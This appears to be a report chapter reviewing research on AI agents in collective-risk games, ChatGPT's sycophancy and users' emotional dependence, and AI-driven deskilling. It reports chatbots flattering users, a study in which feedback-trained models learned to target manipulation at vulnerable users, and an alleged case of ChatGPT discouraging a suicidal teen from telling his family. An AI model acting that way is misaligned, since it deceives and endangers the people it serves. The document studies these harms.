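In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 collective-risk games with the same rules as the 2008 experiment, in which six players with 40 units each must together contribute 120. They tested five language models of the kind a company might use to run many agents at once, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI. In the main set of games, six copies of one model played together, and the chance of losing everything after missing that target ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

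An equal share of the target is 20 units. The table gives the average total each agent contributed, first with the original prompt and then with a prompt in which only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Original prompt: 0% risk | 10% | 90% | Own payoff only: 0% risk | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
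| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the original prompt, every model except Grok contributed between 18 and 22 units at every risk level above zero. Human groups in 2008 responded much more to the level of risk. Still, a very cautious player might contribute even at 10% risk.

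Four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero. Caution cannot explain those payments, and they don't count as restraint because they cost the agent money and protected nobody. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every other level, so its payments depended on whether there was any risk but not on how large it was.

### Neither foresight nor learning

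In separate calls that did not affect the game, the researchers asked agents whether they would earn more on average by paying 2 units every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. Yet the agents that received these questions paid almost the same at low and high risk. Extreme caution could also explain why their payments did not follow their answers, so the payments at zero risk are better evidence of a habit.

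The agents may have treated reaching the target as their task. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach it, but removing that word and other loaded language changed little. Stating the agent's goal had a larger effect. With the goal stated, the Claude and Gemini models contributed almost nothing at zero risk, and GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contributions from 7.7 units at 10% risk to 20.1 at 90%. This is the study's clearest sign of anticipation, since the agents responded to the level of risk without having suffered the loss. The result comes from ten games at each risk level and a single wording of the goal.

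Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may default to an equal split because it is an obvious answer, or that they may have learned in training to pay their share unless told otherwise, but the researchers did not test either idea. The agents did respond to other players, however. When the researchers paired one agent with five simple programs, the programs' behaviour explained most of the variation in what four of the models paid, while the risk explained very little.

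Qwen's agents show that apparent restraint can be misleading. They contributed 2 units in almost all of the first nine rounds, but 95% of them contributed nothing in the last. Their groups missed the target in 108 of 110 games, though they would have reached it every time by repeating their previous contributions.

None of these agents could have learned from a catastrophe. Each decision was a separate call to the model, and the only record of earlier play was the list of past payments in the prompt. In the main set, 143 games missed the target and 96 of those ended in catastrophe, but the agents never saw the outcome. Most of the agents would have paid just as much with nothing at stake, so a company that saw its agents cooperate at 90% risk could be wrong to credit them with foresight.

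### A reserve that shrinks during play

Agents can encounter harm during a game if they share a resource that runs down. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a platform for such games. Most of the models tested failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between agents was key to sustaining the resource.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) followed up on GovSim's finding by studying when overuse begins and whether the agents could have avoided it. Four copies of one model each managed a small electricity producer. Each producer needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so together they were usually 11 kWh short. Each could request energy from a shared reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of demand. Expensive grid power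 covered any remaining shortfall.

The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. Each day it refilled by

refill = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

*S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* is its capacity and *r* sets how fast it refills. The refill is greatest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. The researchers varied *r* so that the greatest possible refill was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a day. They ran three models for 24 rounds, ten times in each setting, and further checks brought the total to 180 runs.

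Each agent had instructions to keep its own power supply going throughout the run, and a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. All three models preserved the reserve when the refill could cover their needs. In the scarcest setting, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model.

There is little sign that agents cut their use while the reserve was falling. If they had stored all their surplus, switched nothing off and requested whatever they still lacked, their requests in the first 12 rounds would have averaged 1.11 times the greatest refill under the game's rules. The reserve would have run out in about round 14. Grok's groups also requested 1.11 times the greatest refill, and they emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average. GPT's groups requested slightly less, 1.04 times. Gemini's requested 1.48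 times, probably because its agents put some of their surplus into the reserve and later asked for it back.

The agents seem to have cut back once the reserve was empty. A typical Grok group then lacked 11 kWh a night for almost ten nights, over 100 kWh in all. It used only about 28 kWh of grid power in the whole run, so it must have made up most of the difference by switching off some of its electricity use. By then the reserve could no longer refill by itself. Earlier, each agent could have kept it roughly half full by switching off about half a kilowatt-hour a night.

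The agents were responding to a measured shortage. Their restraint looks learned from harm, but they had no record of the harm because the prompt showed them the current state of the reserve, not earlier rounds or how much grid power they had used. Cutting demand also spared them expensive grid power, so it was not clearly a sacrifice for the group.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what a planner would do if it chose one policy for all four producers. When each round counted 5% less than the one before, neither the planner nor simulated selfish players ever let the reserve end below half full, so self-interest alone does not explain the collapse. When each round counted 10% less, the selfish players drained the reserve about as far as Grok's agents did.

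The paper therefore compares the agents to impatient optimisers, but it notes that poor planning or a partial understanding of the refill could also explain the result. An agent that simply covered tonight's needs would behave the same way. When the researchers gave the models more room to reason, Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46% to 10%, while the other two models did not improve. Better foresight is the likely reason, since Gemini's agents had no more experience of harm than before.

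### People who let an agent play for them

A person who delegates has to decide how much to hold back before seeing what anyone else does. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested this in a game with a 90% risk, using simple programs rather than language models. In one version, 90 people each picked one of five programs, and in another, 48 people set the rules for their own. Nobody could change a program once play began.

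Groups reached the target in 13 of 15 games with ready-made programs and 7 of 8 with customised ones, compared with 8 of 12 when people played for themselves. With so few groups, chance could easily explain the difference. Groups of three people and three programs succeeded in 11 of 16 games, no better than people alone.

The researchers suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because it stops people from abandoning their plan when others disappoint them. It would have prevented the retaliation that raised pollution in Bologna. But it also prevents people from learning during the game, so any restraint in these programs came from what their owners expected. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

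In a follow-up by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, people could revise their programs after a failure. The 460 participants played in groups of four with a 50% risk, saw the outcome, and then played a second game they hadn't been told about. Delegation did not make groups more successful this time. When players could choose among five amounts each round, 91% of groups playing for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated.

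Among people who delegated, those whose groups failed in the first game raised their payments much more in the second than those whose groups succeeded. Where people played for themselves, groups that had failed paid less in the second game than groups that had succeeded. This might mean that people learn restraint from failure only when they are not reacting to others round by round.

The evidence for that is weak. Only 7 groups of people playing for themselves had failed, and at a 50% risk they lost nothing on average by giving up. Failed groups of delegators had paid too little, so they had an obvious reason to pay more. Some successful groups had paid more than they needed to. Both kinds of group could have corrected their payments without feeling any loss.

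Users may also learn from other people's profits. In simulations by Huynh and colleagues, a population of six agents tended to copy whichever model earned more, which favoured Qwen because Qwen paid least. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers picked models at random. In a population of 30 at moderate and high risk, copying instead favoured Gemini, which paid an equal share. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies in advance and found that copying high earners led larger groups to mostly selfish strategies and poor results.

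### Advice during the game

An AI adviser leaves the choice with the person, who may then suffer the result. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people for 307 five-round games, mostly in groups of five. In each round, players received 10 tokens and had to contribute an average of 6 each to prevent a fictional flood. If they fell short, they had an 80% chance of losing that round's remaining tokens.

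Some players saw a fixed message urging high payments. Others chatted with a language model for at least 30 seconds before finalising their payment. The researchers instructed the model to encourage either higher or lower payments, and in some games it tailored its arguments to how much each player cared about others.

| Advice | Average payment per round | Rounds in which the group reached the target, out of 5 |
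|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| AI urging cooperation | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| AI urging cooperation, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| AI urging selfishness | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| AI urging selfishness, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 |

The cooperative AI had most of its effect in the first round, before any flood could strike. The selfish AI's effect was larger and lasted throughout the game. Tailored selfish advice lowered payments by only 14%, but groups reached the target 46% less often because most had little margin. It also reduced players' average bonus from $0.68 to $0.49.

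The comparison between the two kinds of advice is slightly uneven, because the selfish AI typically suggested paying 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative AI suggested paying only 1 more. Groups without advice also reached the target in three quarters of rounds, so advice had less room to raise the success rate than to lower it.

Players who received tailored selfish advice also went through more floods. Based on missed targets, the expected number was about 2.4 per game, compared with 1 for players without advice. Yet they kept paying less, so these losses were evidently not enough to cancel out the advice. But the AI repeated its argument every round, so the experiment cannot show how players would have responded to the floods alone.

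### Separating a loss from a description of it

None of these experiments separates the effect of experiencing harm from the effect of being told about it. The agents in the collective-risk games never learned of a catastrophe, and those in the energy game had no record of past losses. Some people in the delegation follow-up and the advice experiment experienced failures, but mainly in groups that had paid less to begin with.

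A better test would use the lottery that decides whether a group loses its money after missing the target. Players would know the exact odds and play several games, with a record of earlier results. Some of the groups that missed the target but kept their money would then read about an identical loss in another group. If players who lost money paid more in the next game than those who kept theirs and read nothing, that would be evidence that experience helps. If they also paid more than those who read about the loss, that would be evidence that experience has more effect than a warning. Adding games with zero risk would show which agents pay out of habit.

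This test would work for people, but a language model with no memory between calls would receive both a warning and its own past loss as text in a prompt, so the test would compare two kinds of text. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) makes a similar comparison for individual gambles, giving 20 models either a description of the risks or a history of outcomes.

Training could make the difference between experience and description more substantial. Researchers could train some copies of a model on games in which catastrophes reduce its reward, and others on accurate descriptions of the same catastrophes. They could then compare how much each group contributes in a new game before a catastrophe occurs.

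## ChatGPT's flattery and users' emotional dependence

Training pushes a language model towards whatever its developer rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update that it had trained partly on users' approval. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot flattered people too much. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Emotional dependence, a harm that develops more slowly, means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that is hard to give up or that displaces other people.

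OpenAI gains when people use ChatGPT more, and its users bear most of the harm. By contrast, a farm that pumps too much from a shared well bears part of the harm itself. The harm from ChatGPT reaches OpenAI first as data, if the company collects any, and later as complaints, news reports and lawsuits. The order of events is therefore important evidence about what moved OpenAI to act.

| Date | Event | Kind |
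|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | OpenAI staff debate users' attachment to a companion app; the company bars developers from making "adult content" | Warning and response |
| October 2023 | Researchers find sycophancy in five AI assistants | Warning |
| November 2024 | Researchers show that training on user approval can teach manipulation | Warning |
| March 2025 | A four-week experiment links heavier ChatGPT use to dependence | Measurement |
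| April 2025 | OpenAI releases a flattering update and withdraws it | Visible harm and response |
| August 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders and a less flattering model; the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April, sue | Response and alleged harm |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users seem strongly attached and adds tests for emotional reliance | Measurement and response |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits reach California courts | Alleged harm |
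| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | Response |
| October 2026 | Eight US states sue OpenAI | Response by governments |

### Warnings before 2025

OpenAI's staff saw signs of dependence before ChatGPT existed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a 2020 debate over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

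OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for "adult content". OpenAI showed this restraint years before the lawsuits, but after distress was already visible. It probably lost little by doing so, since Replika was only one of the developers using its technology.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also examined the data on human preferences that developers use in training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. A developer that trains a chatbot to give the answers people prefer can therefore unintentionally teach it to flatter them.

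*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained directly on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could easily miss this.

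*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later analysis of three collections of human preferences, suggests that the pressure towards flattery is uneven. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. OpenAI could not have known from the earlier research how much its own product would flatter people, but it could have measured this. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

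### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

In 2024, some people who tested ChatGPT's new voice before its release told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The voice prompted OpenAI to study users' emotional well-being together with the MIT Media Lab, and the results came out in March 2025.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and collected over 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or any topic). Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum.

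The table gives the estimated effects on three outcomes. A plus sign means a higher score. The last column shows a slope, so its size cannot be compared with the others.

| Outcome | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal topics instead of any topic | Longer daily use (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
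| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The differences between randomly assigned groups were small. The voice results are also hard to interpret, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment affected. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If longer conversations cause dependence, the adjustment hides part of the harm from the engaging voice.

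People who talked to ChatGPT longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after accounting for how they started. But the experiment cannot rule out that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Because no group went without a chatbot, the researchers also could not tell whether ChatGPT caused the slight falls in average loneliness and socialising over the month.

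The experiment did not cover the heavy use that later caused alarm. Its average participant talked to ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day and its heaviest user for 28, while some people in the newspaper investigation used it for many hours a day.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) was smaller but did have a comparison group. For five weeks in the summer of 2024, 89 people used a chatbot for social or emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by about 33 percentage points among the active users. However, the researchers had asked them to discuss their struggles or try to befriend the chatbot, and about a quarter of all participants dropped out. The rise in attachment also doesn't show that users were unable to give the chatbot up.

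The MIT study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some of the researchers' colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't return to the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI trains ChatGPT by scoring its answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the new signal and other changes had together weakened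 the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. People liked the new version and, according to four employees who spoke to the newspaper, were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

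OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. The process did not include its research on emotional reliance either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning rather than a vague unease.

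The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Two days of complaints achieved what the testers had not. This may not show that experience outweighs warning, because the complaints came from many more people and covered far more conversations, so the company learned more from them than it could from the testers. OpenAI might also have lost customers by keeping a version that users mocked, so it was not clearly sacrificing anything by withdrawing it.

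The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was also flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It thus reversed a sudden excess of flattery within days but left a milder form in use for months.

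### Deaths, lawsuits and new safeguards

The newspaper investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These reports alone cannot show how much the chatbot contributed, since people may turn to it because they are already in crisis.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI denying the claim and attributing the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product.

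ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that seven more suits followed in California in early November. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of negligence and of releasing GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. The estate of a Connecticut woman also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. The company had some warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails.

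On 4 August, OpenAI began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. It acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That month it also released GPT-5, a less flattering model that it said cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The Raine family sued later in August, so their lawsuit could not have prompted the first safeguards, but there had already been reports of severe harm to users.

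In October, the company made further changes after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Clinicians compared answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes research by Transluce, an outside nonprofit laboratory, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence.

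Lawsuits have continued despite better models. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a suit over a suicide in April 2026, after these safeguards were in place. The boy's parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas and that OpenAI failed to alert them after he asked it about ending his life.

### A change that users may not notice

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The signs appeared in about 0.03% of messages.

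OpenAI warned that such rare signs are hard to count. If its detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not unusually attached, those errors would equal about 0.1% of all users, or two thirds of the estimate. The detector could also miss people whose dependence never shows in what they write.

A weekly count is also a poor measure of a change that takes months. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often come to rely on chatbots for comfort without planning to. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset with a colleague and gets a kind reply. The next time she is upset, she is a little more likely to turn to the chatbot instead of a friend. Each conversation may help her, so there is no obvious moment to stop.

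Their main evidence comes from the four-week experiment with 981 people. At the start and end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could discuss anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Non-personal conversations made little difference. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the link between heavy use and loneliness.

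The shift in preferences also shows how a dependence scale can miss a change. The scale measures how much people feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they feel without it. People assigned personal topics scored slightly lower on it than people free to choose, yet their preferences moved furthest away from humans. A person might come to confide less in her friends without feeling that she needs the chatbot. Whether these participants did confide less is unknown, because the researchers recorded their stated preferences rather than whom they later talked to.

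The experiment gives less support to the idea that people slide into dependence from routine tasks. Non-personal conversations, the closest to such tasks, hardly changed anyone's preferences in 28 days. The study also did not test whether people noticed the change. Shi and colleagues think many would not, and propose that chatbots tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support.

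A user in this position is like a player facing slow harm in Bonn, whose account grew for 13 rounds while the losses built up. The player could expect a final deduction, but a user who gradually stops calling her friends is never shown a total of what she has lost, and she may blame her friends for the lost contact.

Overreliance is hard to detect from individual messages. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 users of companion chatbots. Behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63% of conversations but in only about 10% of users' turns, scattered through ordinary talk. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. People who donate their chats may not be typical, but the pattern suggests that safeguards need to assess whole conversations. OpenAI has started to look for risks that become clear only over time,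 but has so far focused on self-harm and harm to others.

### Users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. The company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

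OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 and gave declining use as the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also found the model's harmful effects difficult to contain. If few people still used it, OpenAI gave up little by retiring it. Some users still protested, and a researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep the model. One man said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

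Players in the laboratory games had reason to want others to make fewer harmful contributions. People who depend on a chatbot may instead defend it, so complaints can mislead a company that waits for them before acting. Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw one flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and to bring another back in August. The August protests do not prove that GPT-4o harmed the protesters, since people also defend products that help them.

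State governments, by contrast, put pressure on AI companies. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the eight states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that lead users to trust it too much. They want penalties, changes to how the chatbot treats young users, and the profits OpenAI made from young people it harmed.

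The states have not proved these allegations in court. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, pointed to protections such as parental controls and break reminders, and offered to work with states on realistic rules.

### Waiting for harm or waiting for evidence

One reading of this history is that OpenAI acted only after people had suffered. It had no sycophancy test ready when it released the April update, set aside the idea of break reminders until severe cases emerged, and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025.

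A more favourable reading is that OpenAI was already studying the harm and acted once the evidence was firm. It began its study with MIT in autumn 2024, before any of these lawsuits, and employees were already working on sycophancy tests when the April update came out. Staff who doubted the MIT study had good reason to, because it could not show that heavy use caused dependence.

But the reports that followed could not show this either. They did show how badly some users had fared, which an average score on a five-point scale could not. OpenAI may therefore have learned from the reports rather than simply reacted to bad publicity. The public record doesn't show which, because the information and the publicity arrived together.

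OpenAI also applied uneven standards of evidence. It released the April update because a small number of users had liked it, despite its own testers' doubts. Yet some employees thought a month-long randomised experiment with 981 people was too weak to justify reminding users to take a break.

There are sometimes good reasons to wait. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers that resembles Collingridge's, and warns that acting too early can lock in measures that do not work. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so OpenAI would have risked little by trying one in March 2025.

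## Loss of skill and judgement: slow AI harms with no visible victim

OpenAI heard about the harm to its users through complaints, news reports and lawsuits. But a doctor who slowly loses skill because AI helps her may never prompt a complaint, since neither she nor her patients can see what she missed. Researchers call this loss deskilling. Because it rarely makes headlines, it is a useful check on conclusions drawn from scandals.

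At first, deskilling mainly harms the people who rely on AI and those they serve. It becomes a shared harm if too few professionals can still catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital that makes its doctors practise without AI pays for that training, but other hospitals can then hire those doctors, so each hospital has a reason to leave the training to others.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who were used to it performed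 without it.

In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. If AI caused the whole drop, about 60 more patients in every 1,000 left with an undetected adenoma. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, so most of the missed adenomas were probably less dangerous.

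The study was observational and had no comparison group of similar centres working without AI during the same months. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the patients may have differed in other ways.

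The examinations with AI give some support to these objections. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, even though a randomised trial had found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth. Deskilling could explain this drop only if it outweighed the software's help, whereas heavier workloads or different patients would lower detection with or without AI. But the drop could also be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated AI's benefits, because doctors in those trials had already come to rely on AI and did worse without it.

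### Newer studies of doctors

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same decline in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The trial counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

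| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, same period | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing AI than before having it. But the figures for experienced doctors are also compatible with a drop of about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one.

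Both results could be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have paid less attention on days without AI rather than lost a skill.

Other studies are more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a Japanese study that found no decline in performance in examinations without AI over three years, though it covered a single centre and its team included developers of the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from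 October 2026, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skills in only one study, the Polish one.

### Learning to program or calculate with AI

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, which ran the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

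In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 667 Americans to solve fraction problems and gave about half of them a chatbot that could supply the answers. After 11 problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more alone. The chatbot group got 71% right and the others 77%. People who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, although participants chose how to use the chatbot.

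The session lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying once the help ended. Neither trial shows the effects of years of AI use.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement, except among users who had qualified for elite contests. These records cannot show that AI caused the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can easily see when people use skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

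### Users who hand over their judgement

People can also let AI decide what to believe or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs**, as when the chatbot confirms a user's delusion.
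- **Handing over value judgements**, as when a user relies on it to decide who is right in a quarrel.
- **Handing over actions**, as when a user repeatedly sends a partner messages that the chatbot wrote.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

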